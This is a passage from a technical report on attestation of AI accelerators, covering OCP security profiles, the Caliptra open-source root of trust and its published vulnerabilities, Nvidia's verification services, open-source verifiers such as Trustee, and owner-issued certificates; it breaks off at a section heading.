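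The general profile also addresses the problem that SPDM doesn't define what most measurement indices mean. It requires a device to present its evidence in one of two standard formats, either an IETF token for attestation claims or the Trusted Computing Group's format for DICE evidence in SPDM. A device that doesn't provide a measurement manifest must put the IETF token at index 240. A verifier could then find and read the evidence without a separate table for each chip, though it would still need reference values to compare it against.

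Neither profile requires DICE. Palmer and colleagues let a manufacturer generate the identity key on the chip or inject it at the factory, and describe DICE compliance as optional. A GPU could therefore meet every OCP requirement for SPDM without using DICE, and AMD's DICE claim for the MI350 series doesn't show that those GPUs meet an OCP profile.

The accelerator draft is also written for a server's operator rather than its tenants. For a single card, the BMC authenticates the card and reads its measurements before managing it. A base board with several GPUs has its own management controller, and the server's BMC requests attestation from that controller through Redfish. Both routes are out-of-band, so a GPU could satisfy the draft and still give a tenant no way to check it from inside a virtual machine. The H100's own report, by contrast, comes through the driver.

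### What large buyers ask for

In October 2023, Microsoft announced that it was working with AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia on common OCP requirements for managing GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *OCP targets standard for GPU management* (2023). Security was only part of the reason. Blocker and colleagues complain that every new accelerator design takes significant time and effort to bring into service because each vendor manages its hardware differently. Vendors also face different demands from each customer. The draft by Blocker and colleagues lists attestation alongside temperature sensors, power limits and firmware updates.

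Adoption may spread even if few tenants ever ask for evidence, partly because a cloud company wants one program that can check and manage every card it buys. A vendor that ignores the common interface makes its product harder to deploy. Operators have also pushed suppliers of other components toward a common interface. In *Setting the Security Standard* (Lagar Cavilla, 2022), a presentation to the storage industry, OCP's message to makers of solid-state drives was to use SPDM 1.2 or later instead of inventing their own methods. OpenPRoT's *SPDM*, part of the specification for an open-source root-of-trust project, also takes version 1.2 as its baseline and requires alignment with the general OCP profile.

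OCP's newest set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., dates from January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes it as a shared baseline that buyers can cite instead of writing their own security requirements for each purchase. For firmware, it calls for:

- post-quantum signatures on production releases
- protection against downgrades
- measurement by a root of trust, with the results available through SPDM 1.5 or later

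The SPDM version is surprising, because even version 1.4 dates only from 2025. If the article gives the correct version, the requirement must be meant for future designs, because chips already in data centres are very unlikely to meet it.

S.O.L.I.D. also requires a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra, but the article lists this requirement under "Platform", which covers an accelerator only if it is a standalone product. A GPU card inside a server must meet separate root-of-trust requirements, including protection against physical fault attacks.

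Approved outside companies check devices through an older OCP programme, S.A.F.E., and have published reports on their findings since 2023. S.A.F.E. has no pass mark of its own, and a device that misses a S.O.L.I.D. requirement doesn't automatically fail. The reviewer records the gap and explains whether the device is still secure without the feature. A review doesn't guarantee that a device provides signed measurements, so a buyer who insists on them has to read the report or write the requirement into the contract.

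Semiconductor Engineering's article predicts that S.O.L.I.D. and S.A.F.E. will become the default baseline for companies buying data-centre hardware. The article also promotes a S.A.F.E. review service from Keysight, a maker of test equipment, so its forecast deserves some caution. The general OCP profile already requires manufacturers to provide a statement of how their device meets each critical requirement, and a prospective customer for an MI350 or any other accelerator can ask for that statement before ordering.

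## Caliptra, the open-source root of trust

Caliptra is a root of trust whose developers publish both the circuit design and the firmware, so anyone can inspect it. The root of trust in an Nvidia GPU is proprietary, so customers can't inspect the code and circuits on which all the GPU's evidence depends. A manufacturer builds Caliptra into its own processor, network chip or accelerator, rather than adding a separate chip. There, Caliptra performs DICE and signs evidence.

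AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* described it as a source of cryptographic proof about the hardware that protects confidential workloads. The Open Compute Project publishes the main versions of the specification. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open hardware, has overseen the code since December 2022, when it announced that Caliptra had joined (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

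Anyone can use the code for free, and anyone who signs a contributor agreement can propose changes. The four founders control the project's direction. According to slides from the CHIPS Alliance, they settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so any three can overrule the fourth. They also decide who may use the Caliptra trademark.

The specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) limits what Caliptra does because companies can agree more easily on a narrow design. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern chip and creates its DICE certificates in under 200 milliseconds.

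### The key ladder

The chip's fuses hold the UDS in encrypted form. When the chip powers on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the UDS, derives the first secrets from it and immediately clears it. Caliptra's ROM can instruct the hardware to use the resulting keys but has no access to the UDS. Each key lower in the hierarchy depends on the secrets above it.

| Key | New input | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
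| IDevID | UDS | the manufacturer |
| LDevID | field entropy | the IDevID key |
| FMC alias key | hash of the FMC, debug and security state, hash of the owner's public keys | the LDevID key |
| Runtime alias key | hash of the runtime firmware | the FMC alias key |

The IDevID and LDevID do not depend on firmware, so no patch changes them. A patch to the runtime firmware changes only the last key in the table. Turning on debugging changes the last two keys, and the FMC alias certificate records the new debug state, as DICE requires.

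Caliptra adds an owner's key to the usual DICE scheme, so its firmware needs signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner. A verifier can check that the right owner approved the firmware by reading the hash of the owner's keys in the FMC alias certificate. The manufacturer can also provide fuses for this hash. If the chip passes the fused value to Caliptra, Caliptra won't start firmware that the owner hasn't signed.

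### How field entropy protects the owner

Suppose an employee at a supplier copies a chip's UDS before delivery. The thief can compute the IDevID private key, use it to certify a false LDevID, and create every key below that. The owner can counter this by giving the chip a second secret after it arrives:

1. The owner instructs the chip to burn field entropy into its fuses.
2. The owner resets the chip, and Caliptra derives a new LDevID from the UDS and the field entropy together.
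3. The owner records the new LDevID and from then on accepts only keys that chain to it.

The thief can still compute the IDevID but not the new LDevID.

Enrolment is the weak point, because a thief who has the IDevID key could intercept the connection while the owner is recording the new LDevID and substitute a false one signed with that key. The signature would be valid, so the owner needs another way to confirm that the LDevID came from the chip, such as a direct connection that no remote attacker can reach. After enrolment, the owner should no longer accept the IDevID key's signature on any other LDevID for that chip.

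Field entropy also doesn't help if an attacker reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example while the chip is away for repair. The supply is only 32 bytes, which the specification describes as four 8-byte slots in one place and two 16-byte slots in another. Each slot works only once, so a second-hand buyer may find none left. The programme for an October 2026 summit (CHIPS Alliance, 2026) includes a Microsoft talk on refreshing a chip's certificates without using many fuses, which could ease this limit.

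Field entropy gives no extra protection to a tenant who distrusts the chip's owner, because the owner controls enrolment.

Version 2.0 reduces the risk of the UDS being stolen at the factory by letting Caliptra generate it with its own random number generator. The manufacturer can still generate the UDS elsewhere and write it into the chip, as in version 1.0, so a buyer has to ask which method the factory used.

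### Signing SPDM responses without the key

The keys in the table attest to Caliptra's own firmware. A GPU runs other firmware, including the program that answers SPDM requests. That program needs a way to sign its responses.

Caliptra signs for it through the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), described earlier, so the program never holds a key. The DPE stores a tree of "contexts", each of which holds the measurement of a piece of firmware. Before one program starts another, it can ask Caliptra to add a child context with the new program's measurement. An SPDM exchange would then work roughly as follows:

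1. The SPDM program gives Caliptra the handle for its context and asks for a certificate for the matching key.
2. The program sends the certificate chain to the requester and later receives a request with a nonce.
3. The program hashes the SPDM transcript and asks Caliptra to sign the hash.
4. Caliptra derives the key from its own secret and the measurements in that context and all the contexts above it. It signs the hash and returns only the signature.

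Caliptra signs the hash without checking the measurements in the transcript, so a verifier should still check the certificate first, as with any DICE chip. Caliptra itself writes that certificate, which should contain a measurement of the SPDM program.

### From the 1.x core to the 2.x subsystem

The dates below come from the CHIPS Alliance roadmap. The formal specifications for 1.0 and 2.0 followed a month and three months later.

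| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | identity, measurement, attestation, DPE |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | bug fixes, faster signature checks |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | secure boot for the whole chip, control unit for the manufacturer's firmware, ML-DSA |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | ML-KEM, key management for encrypted drives |

Caliptra 1.x is only a core that works beside the manufacturer's own root of trust. In this arrangement, called passive mode, the manufacturer's ROM hashes the next program, sends the hash to Caliptra and starts the program. That program does the same for the one after it. Caliptra stores and signs the hashes but can't check them, so it would sign a false report if the ROM sent the hash of the approved program but started a different one.

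In a review for Microsoft, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023), the security firm NCC Group pointed out that another part of the chip had to load Caliptra's firmware, and that Caliptra could not measure that part. The manufacturer's loader was therefore the real root of trust for measurement. NCC Group urged the project to let Caliptra load its own firmware.

Version 2.x keeps passive mode but adds a subsystem in which Caliptra controls much more of the boot:

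1. A component outside the chip, typically the BMC, sends Caliptra's firmware over a management bus. Caliptra's ROM checks its signatures, measures it and starts it.
2. Caliptra checks a signed list of the chip's other firmware.
3. Caliptra checks and starts the firmware for the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), a small processor for code specific to that chip.
4. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware, and Caliptra authorises each piece.

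This largely answers NCC Group's objection, although the MCU also has its own ROM, which runs as soon as the chip powers on. A buyer told only that a chip "has Caliptra" still doesn't know whether Caliptra checked the chip's firmware or just signed the hashes it received.

### Adams Bridge

Adams Bridge is the circuit in Caliptra 2.x that speeds up post-quantum cryptography. The first version handled ML-DSA signatures. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft post by Bryankel (2025), announced a second version with ML-KEM key exchange and protection against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a key from measurements such as the chip's power use.

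Caliptra's post-quantum hardware, Adams Bridge, takes up about 32% of the complete subsystem's logic gates (521,368 of 1,640,145), according to Kelly (2025), *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*. The elliptic-curve circuit uses 270,156 gates. Adams Bridge also needs 64 KB of dedicated memory.

Caliptra 2.x can sign its certificates with both P-384 and ML-DSA-87, so a new accelerator that uses it could leave the factory with a post-quantum identity.

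### The 2023 assessment

NCC Group reviewed version 0.9 of Caliptra in August and September 2023, before the first release. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), this was one of the first reviews under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, which NCC Group had helped to design.

Kisliakov and colleagues reported 26 findings: none critical, 2 high-risk, 5 medium, 6 low and 13 informational. One of the two high-risk flaws was in secure boot. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and its code didn't claim the circuit in a single uninterruptible step. Malicious firmware elsewhere in the chip could therefore make Caliptra verify a clean image but load a malicious one.

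The other high-risk flaw was in the DPE. When a program added a new context, it could change a setting in the parent context that also affected the parent's other children. Caliptra could then certify one key for a program but sign with a different one, so the signature would not match the certificate.

The developers fixed 25 of the 26 findings by 13 October. The report's summary says they fixed all of them, but its table marks one informational finding, about handles that stay the same after an error, as an accepted risk.

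Kisliakov and colleagues praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and found only one low-impact memory flaw. But Rust lets programmers switch off its checks in marked blocks, and the firmware had hundreds of these, too many to review in the time available. The consultants looked only briefly at the circuit design, which was outside their scope. They considered the defences against physical fault attacks incomplete and recommended adding hardware sensors, because software defences only lower an attacker's success rate.

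### Flaws found since

Between June and August 2026, the project published five vulnerabilities in Caliptra's core firmware and ROM.

| Vulnerability | Severity | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | high | get MCU firmware past Caliptra's check during a live update |
| CVE-2026-6458 | medium | change the start of certain encrypted messages without detection |
| CVE-2026-7328 | medium | make Caliptra use memory addresses it hasn't checked, and so disable it |
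| CVE-2026-11835 | medium | replace firmware after Caliptra has checked it |
| CVE-2026-11836 | low | use a debug-unlock token on a device it wasn't issued for |

CVE-2026-11835 matters most for attestation. During an update, Caliptra's ROM checks the new firmware in memory that other parts of the chip can access, then copies it into its own memory. An attacker who already controls the MCU can change the firmware between the two steps. Caliptra then runs the altered version while its evidence still contains the hash of the approved one, according to *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. A remote verifier would not detect the change. DICE⋆ avoids this by checking and running the same copy.

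The medium rating partly reflects how much access the attacker needs, which is little reassurance to a customer who distrusts the company running the server. The attacker also needs control of the MCU, but CVE-2026-5818 might give them that on a chip with version 2.1.0 of both the ROM and the runtime firmware. Nvidia's security researchers found that flaw, according to Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026), and versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 fix it. A firmware update can't repair CVE-2026-11835 in the same way, because the faulty code is in the ROM of versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. That design was about a year old when the flaw became public, so few finished chips are likely to contain the flaw.

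MacDonald and colleagues reviewed the 295 changes made to Caliptra's core firmware after the 2.1.0 release of March 2026 and counted fixes for 34 security-relevant bugs, only five of which had a published vulnerability number. Some of the other 29 affected attestation directly. In one, Caliptra checked a piece of firmware but recorded the hash that the caller had supplied instead of the one it had verified. In another, the DICE measurements left out the subsystem's operating mode, so a verifier couldn't learn the mode from them.

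MacDonald and colleagues also gave the old code to their AI agents, which found 17 of the 34 bugs with the better of two models. In current code, maintainers confirmed 37 new findings in the runtime firmware, though some may be duplicates. They confirmed nine more in the MCU's ROM and communication code. A scan of the runtime firmware with the better model cost about $31.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

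In 2022, SemiAnalysis predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in every compute, networking and storage-controller chip they bought for their data centres. Four years later, there is little public evidence that their requirements are that broad.

| Company | What it or the project has said | Names a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Axiado | Caliptra 1.0 is an option in its TCU server-management chips | yes |
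| AMD | committed to Caliptra in server chips | no |
| Google | adding it to its own chips and asking suppliers to include it | no |
| Microsoft | committed to it in its own cloud chips, and reports "broad adoption" | no |

Axiado has demonstrated its version of Caliptra with AMD server processors and SPDM, but its chip manages a server and isn't an AI accelerator. Google's request to suppliers covers GPUs, according to Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*, but that doesn't mean any supplier has complied.

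None of these announcements identifies an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. The specification lists data-centre GPUs among its targets, and a manufacturer might have included Caliptra without saying so. Nvidia is a founder of the project, but its documented GPUs use Nvidia's own root of trust.

According to Kelly's slides, Microsoft put the Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip that stores cryptographic keys, in all its new Azure servers in 2025. The slides list Caliptra as a separate technology.

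### What published source code can prove

Bryankel argues that openness lets outsiders verify a manufacturer's security claims, and that a shared design lets companies focus on one implementation. The record supports much of this. NCC Group published its findings in full, Nvidia found a serious flaw in code that its competitors also use, and university researchers could test the firmware without buying a chip. By contrast, Oxide found the hidden patching mechanism in NXP's ROM by chance.

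Openness helps attackers too. *SYNFI* (2022), a paper on testing OpenTitan, another open root of trust, notes that buyers of closed designs have to trust the manufacturer, but that an attacker can search an open design for weaknesses. Cheap AI scans make this search easier for both attackers and defenders. A flaw in a shared ROM could also affect chips from several manufacturers at once, and none of them could patch it.

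Although Caliptra is open source, the latest draft of the DPE specification it relied on was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group in 2023. NCC Group therefore had to review Caliptra's code against an older version.

The specification calls for manufacturers to use the published design without changes, but a buyer can't see whether a finished chip follows it. Manufacturers still have to turn the design into a physical layout, add their own fuses and source of randomness, and have a factory make the chip. The specification doesn't cover this physical integration, testing after manufacture, or certification.

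An outsider could check the FMC and runtime firmware by compiling the published source and comparing the hashes with those in the chip's certificates, if the manufacturer used the published versions and compiling the source always gives the same file. Nothing measures the ROM or the circuits, so a chip with a modified ROM could report the expected hashes and sign them with a key that the manufacturer had certified. The buyer's only assurance that the chip contained the real Caliptra would be the manufacturer's certificate.

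An accelerator with a perfect copy of Caliptra would also run a great deal of proprietary firmware. Caliptra can report the hash of that firmware, and in subsystem mode it can refuse a version without the right signature. But the hash only identifies the firmware, so an outsider who can't read the source code still has to trust the manufacturer about what it does.

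## Who checks the evidence, and how far open standards replace vendor services

A GPU's signed report doesn't help a customer until someone has checked it. For Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia nearly always does part of that work. It runs one online service that checks reports, another that supplies reference values, and a third that shows whether certificates have been revoked. Other companies and open-source projects also offer verifiers, but by default these depend on Nvidia's services.

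### From a report to a decision

Suppose the company that wants to run its model on a rented GPU encrypts the model and keeps the key on a server it controls. Software in the rented virtual machine has to pass attestation to get the key:

1. The company's server sends a nonce.
2. The virtual machine collects the GPU's report and certificates, along with the processor's report on the virtual machine itself.
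3. A verifier checks the signatures, the nonce and the revocation status of the certificates, and compares the GPU's measurements with Nvidia's manifests.
4. The verifier returns its results in a signed token.
5. The company's server checks the token, applies its own policy and releases the key.

Intel (2026) gives a sample token for two Blackwell GPUs. The entries for the first one include:

| Entry | Value | Meaning |
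|---|---|---|
| measres | success | the measurements match the manifests |
| dbgstat | disabled | debugging is off |
| secboot | true | secure boot is on |
| driver version | 590.48.01 | the driver release named in the report |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | the VBIOS release named in the report |

The token also has a single true-or-false result for all the GPUs. An old release can still match its own manifest, so the company's server should also check the versions.

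The sample token doesn't include the GPU's 64 measurements. If the company later doubts a "success" result, it needs the original report to repeat the comparison, so it should keep the reports as well as the tokens.

### What Nvidia's services receive and return

The last column of this table lists what the design allows, not what Nvidia is known to have done.

| Service | Receives | Returns | What Nvidia could do |
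|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | a GPU's report and certificates | a signed token with the results | refuse to judge a GPU, or return a false result |
| Manifest service | the name of a driver, VBIOS or other firmware release | the signed manifest for that release | withhold a manifest, or approve harmful firmware |
| Revocation service | a certificate's identifier | a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" | stop answering, or leave a stolen key unrevoked |

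According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to NRAS, the service runs in an attested enclave, a protected area of a cloud machine that can prove what software it runs. This helps against an intruder in that cloud but does little for a customer who distrusts Nvidia, because Nvidia also supplies the manifests and revocation data.

Nvidia generates the manifests as part of each driver and VBIOS build, according to its *Introduction* to the manifest service. A page on the IETF's wiki describes an outside examination of this service in April 2025. One request to the service returns a list of all the manifests, and another returns the manifest for a chosen release.

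Each manifest covers a release rather than a single GPU, so every customer on that release should get the same file. If Nvidia sent one customer a special manifest that approved altered firmware, the customer could discover this by comparing its copy with other customers' copies.

A customer can also save a manifest in case Nvidia withdraws it, but the copy may not stay valid for as long as the GPU is in use. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's certificates expire in the year 9999, while the certificates for the VBIOS and driver manifests expire in October and December 2027. After those dates, a verifier that enforces expiry would presumably reject the saved copies unless Nvidia had re-signed the manifests.

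The revocation service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to check whether a certificate's issuer has revoked it. The example response in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. A verifier can include a nonce in its request so that nobody can pass off an older "good" response as new. Because the GPU's certificates effectively never expire, Nvidia can withdraw one only by revoking it.

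### Access and privacy

Before August 2025, anyone could use the three services without an account. Nvidia announced that it would require access keys from 15 August, but also said it would limit the rate of requests made without one. Nvidia apparently still answers requests without a key, because Intel warned in June 2026 that NRAS might throttle them.

The January 2025 terms for free use (Nvidia, 2025) allow only internal testing, development and research. Nvidia promises no level of service and forbids customers to use the output for competing products without its written approval. That rule might cover a company selling a rival verification service. Nvidia publishes its current verification software under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can copy, change and sell it, but the restrictions apply to the data the software needs.

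Nvidia also collects the IP addresses of its services' users and the identities of their GPUs, so it can learn which network checked which GPU, and when. It says it deletes this information when it no longer needs it. Checking reports locally reveals less, because a request for a manifest only has to name a release, but a revocation request for the GPU's own certificate still identifies the GPU.

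### What a local verifier still has to fetch

With local verification, the customer's own software compares the measurements. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a setup in which that software still contacts the manifest and revocation services, so verification fails on an isolated network when the revocation request times out.

For isolated sites, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and revocation data on the customer's premises. According to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, access requires an agreement with the company.

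| | NRAS | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | Nvidia | the customer | the customer |
| Source of manifests | Nvidia | Nvidia, online | a stored copy from Nvidia |
| Source of revocation status | Nvidia | Nvidia, online | a stored copy from Nvidia |
| Needs a connection during the check | yes | yes | no |

A customer could build a similar store without Trust Outpost. The store would need Nvidia's root certificates for GPUs and for manifests, the manifest for every release the customer uses, and recent revocation responses.

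The revocation answers are the hardest part to keep up to date. Suppose an isolated site imports them every Monday and accepts them all week, even though each is valid for only a day. If Nvidia revokes a stolen key on Tuesday, the site will keep trusting it for six more days. If the site enforces the one-day limit, it has to import new answers every day or stop attesting its GPUs.

Nvidia recommends NRAS, as the title of its *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows. One argument for NRAS is that a local verifier often runs in the same virtual machine as the GPU's driver. An attacker who controls that virtual machine can make the verifier report success whatever the GPU sends, but can't reach NRAS, which signs its results. However, the customer can get the same protection by running its own verifier on a separate machine, so this isn't a reason for Nvidia to do the checking.

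### Intel Trust Authority

Intel Trust Authority is Intel's online verification service. When a virtual machine uses Nvidia GPUs, Intel checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service, NRAS. Intel then checks the certificate behind the token NRAS returns and copies that token into its own. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

Intel's service and NRAS, which Intel describes as independent verifiers, each check a different chip. Intel's signature on the combined token is therefore not a second check of the GPU.

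If NRAS is down or times out, Intel issues no token, even if the processor's evidence is sound. The nonce can also expire during a long delay. Intel advises customers to program their software to retry. For the company in the example, the model stays secret during an outage because its server won't release the key without a token. But a fault at Nvidia can stop work on hardware that is running normally.

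Intel has since added an optional local verifier that replaces the call to NRAS, so an NRAS outage need not stop attestation. The verifier still gets manifests and revocation status from two other Nvidia services, and an outage of those could stop attestation. In June 2026, Intel was still improving how the verifier handles errors.

### Trustee

Confidential Containers is an open-source project for running packaged applications inside confidential virtual machines. Its verifier, Trustee, also controls the release of secrets. Nvidia's *Attestation*, a guide to using the project with Nvidia GPUs, describes three parts:

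- The Key Broker Service receives requests and releases secrets.
- The Attestation Service checks the evidence.
- The Reference Value Provider Service stores the expected measurements.

By default, Trustee does not release a secret to anyone who hasn't presented valid evidence. The company in the example could run Trustee on its own server, which doesn't need a GPU.

Running Trustee doesn't automatically give the company control over the GPU check. According to Nvidia, a new installation sends GPU evidence to Nvidia's NRAS by default. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* gives the same default for the commercial version. With this default, Trustee applies the owner's policy to the result NRAS returns.

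Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* also describes a local mode, in which Trustee compares the GPU's measurements with hashes the owner entered, without contacting Nvidia. But version 1.12 of Red Hat's software for confidential containers doesn't support this mode. Red Hat classes all of its Nvidia GPU attestation as a preview feature and doesn't recommend it for production.

An owner who used local mode would have to find the right hashes. For the processor, Red Hat provides a tool that generates the virtual machine's expected measurements for the owner's setup. These are predictable because the owner chooses the software in the virtual machine. The owner can't generate expected measurements for the GPU's closed firmware and would have to copy the hashes from Nvidia's manifests or from an already trusted GPU.

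Open-source verifiers can also lag behind new hardware. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, used Trustee to check an Intel virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 GPU. Trustee didn't recognise all of the H200's measurements, so the researchers skipped the unknown ones. An altered component would have passed if its hash was among those skipped.

The check took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. Schambach and colleagues ran Trustee on the same server as the virtual machine and stored Intel's certificates in advance to avoid network delays, so the check should take longer with a remote verifier. Still, a delay of about a second matters little to a customer who checks a GPU once before loading a model.

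### CoRIM manifests and Veraison

A verifier that checks chips from several manufacturers needs their reference values in a common format, such as CoRIM. A CoRIM file contains one or more modules, each of which describes a piece of hardware and gives its expected measurements.

In April 2025, Nvidia used CoRIM only for ConnectX-7, one of its network chips. Its GPU manifests used SWID, an older XML format for describing software. Nvidia has since documented CoRIM files for BlueField-3, and also provides them for ConnectX-8 and GB200 switch trays.

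The IETF page describes the file for one ConnectX-7 firmware release. The file contains five measurements, of which four are SHA-512 hashes and one is a plain value. Nvidia hadn't documented the plain value for ConnectX-7, so the page's interpretation of it as a version number is based on an analogy with BlueField-3.

The file also shows how a manufacturer can use a standard format and still create extra work for verifiers. The part that should describe the hardware gives only the vendor, "NVIDIA", while the product appears in the identifiers of the file and its module. A verifier that combined the values for several Nvidia products in one database would need additional code to keep each product's values separate.

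Veraison is an open-source project that builds components for attestation verifiers. Nvidia's instructions for checking switch trays use its command-line tool, cocli, to read CoRIM files. The user first has to delete six bytes from the start of each file. These appear to be the two format markers that also had to be removed on the IETF page, because a later draft of CoRIM had dropped them.

Nvidia tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value in the file. That makes sense for serial numbers, which differ on every device. But a verifier that follows the rule can't detect a change in any measurement Nvidia leaves out of the file, so an owner should find out which ones are missing.

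These instructions cover Veraison's tool for reading manifests. They don't show that a Veraison verifier can judge a GPU's report.

### Certificates that owners issue

An owner can rely less on the manufacturer's certificates by issuing its own, as earlier sections described for LDevIDs. The Open Compute Project (OCP) is drafting a shared method for this, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and Nvidia.

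The draft addresses a weakness in SPDM's GET_CSR command. When an owner asks a chip for a new key to certify, the chip signs its answer only with that key. The signature shows that someone holds the key, but not that the key belongs to the chip, so an attacker on the connection could substitute their own key.

Under the OCP scheme, the chip puts its answer in an envelope and signs the envelope with an attestation key that the owner can already check:

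1. The owner sends a nonce and the number of the key it wants to certify.
2. The chip returns the public key, the nonce and a list of what the key depends on, such as the FMC or the owner's fuses.
3. The owner checks the signature on the envelope against the manufacturer's certificates.
4. The owner issues a certificate for the new key and installs it on the chip.

The owner therefore has to trust the manufacturer's certificates only at enrolment. If someone stole Nvidia's signing keys a year later, they could create certificates for fake GPUs, but a verifier that accepted only the owner's certificates would reject the fakes and still recognise the GPUs already enrolled. Enrolling new GPUs would become much harder, because the owner could no longer rely on Nvidia's certificates to identify real ones. The OCP says an owner may have other evidence at enrolment, which could include delivery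 records.

A tenant could issue a certificate too. In the OCP's example, the tenant certifies a key that depends on the operator's settings and the FMC. If the operator changes either, the chip derives a different key, and the certificate no longer applies until the operator reverses the change. A tenant who wants to withdraw the certificate permanently needs a revocation list, which the draft doesn't cover.

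The scheme isn't ready for general use. Several sections of the draft are still empty, including the one on confidential computing. The scheme also relies on SPDM 1.3, while Nvidia introduced attestation in its network chips with SPDM 1.1.

### Which dependencies open standards remove

| The customer depends on the manufacturer for | Effect of open standards | Who the customer relies on instead |
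|---|---|---|
| Message format | they remove most of it | nobody, except for the manufacturer's own additions |
| Verification software | they remove it | whoever writes and runs the verifier |
| Revocation | they move part of it | the owner, for certificates it issued |
| Identity certificates | they move it after enrolment | the owner |
| Reference values | they leave it | still the manufacturer |
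| Meaning of measurements | they leave most of it | still the manufacturer |
| Firmware signing | they leave it | still the manufacturer |
| Manufacture of the secret | they leave it | still the manufacturer |

**Message format and verification software.** Suppose a cloud operator that uses Nvidia chips buys accelerators from a second manufacturer, and the new chips sign their measurements over SPDM and come with CoRIM manifests. The operator can keep its SPDM program, certificate checker and policy software, but has to add a new root certificate, new manifests and a new table of what each measurement means. Without the standards, it would have to rewrite nearly all of that software, which would make it harder to leave Nvidia.

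This only works if the second manufacturer publishes enough information for others to check its chips. AMD's public documents for the MI350 series, for example, don't provide enough. An SPDM verifier also needs some extra code to handle each manufacturer's additions, such as the opaque data in an H100 report.

An owner that issues its own certificates can revoke one immediately, for instance when it sends a chip away for repair, and can run the revocation lookup service (OCSP) on its own network. But neither OCSP nor SPDM can detect that a thief has copied a key. If Nvidia discovers that keys leaked from a factory, owners have to hear about it from Nvidia and then revoke their own certificates for those chips.

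**Identity certificates.** When an owner enrols a chip, the manufacturer still decides whether it counts as genuine. After that, the owner's certificate can replace the manufacturer's in daily checks. A tenant who relies on the owner's certificate trusts the owner instead of the manufacturer, so the certificate doesn't help a tenant who wants to check the owner.

CoRIM standardises how a manufacturer records its approved measurements, called reference values, but the manufacturer still chooses them. An owner could instead collect reference values from its own GPUs. If 999 of its 1,000 identical GPUs report the same hash and one reports a different hash, the owner should investigate that GPU. The difference might be harmless, like the memory repairs that made some Hopper GPUs fail attestation. Comparing GPUs this way would not reveal a flaw or backdoor present in all 1,000.

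Nvidia lists six kinds of data that it measures on a GPU: hardware configuration, firmware and VBIOS, the hardware's state at start-up, its state while running, microcode from the driver, and "signed opaque data". The list doesn't show which of the 64 measurement records belongs to which kind. The OCP's general profile would help because it requires evidence in a standard format. However, manufacturers don't have to adopt it.

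An owner who finds a flaw in an Nvidia GPU's firmware can't fix it, because the GPU starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Caliptra can also require the owner's signature, which lets owners block new firmware but not install their own.

The customer can't tell whether the manufacturer kept a copy of a chip's secret, although Caliptra's field entropy lets the owner add another secret later. Nvidia's terms for its free services list a "device unique identity key pair" among the data Nvidia collects. This is probably loose wording for the public key, since the private key should never leave the GPU, but a customer can't confirm that from outside.

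Open standards help a lot with outages, incompatible tools and being tied to one supplier. They help much less if the customer distrusts the manufacturer, or a government that could put pressure on it, because the manufacturer still decides which chips are genuine and which firmware is good.

### Whether an audit could supply reference values

The OCP's S.A.F.E. programme, in which outside companies review firmware, may be a second source of reference values. NCC Group, one of the reviewers, says each review starts with a threat model, which sets out the attacks the device should withstand. IOActive (2026), which also offers these reviews, delivers a confidential full report and a digitally signed short one for publication. Microsoft says the short report covers the origin of the firmware's code, among other subjects.

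A reviewer with confidential access to a GPU's source code could go further and produce an independent reference value:

1. Compile the reviewed code and confirm that the result matches the firmware that the manufacturer ships.
2. Work out the measurement that the GPU will report for this firmware.
3. Publish that measurement in the signed short report.

A customer's verifier could then require every firmware measurement to appear in both the manufacturer's manifest and the reviewer's report, so the manufacturer's approval alone would no longer be enough for that customer to accept new firmware.

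The second step is difficult. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the developer also asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU. The reply gave the location of the firmware files but no method for reproducing the measurements. Hashing a file might not give the reported value, because the GPU may measure only part of the file or process it first. Some measurements also describe fuses or hardware state, which nobody can derive from source code alone. The reviewer would need Nvidia's help with both problems.

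A published hash wouldn't mean the firmware was safe either, because S.A.F.E. has no pass mark. The customer would have to decide which flaws to accept and trust the reviewer to have looked closely enough. A GPU's firmware also does far more than the Caliptra firmware that NCC Group reviewed. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on the channel between the driver and the H100's resource manager.

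### What reproducible builds would add

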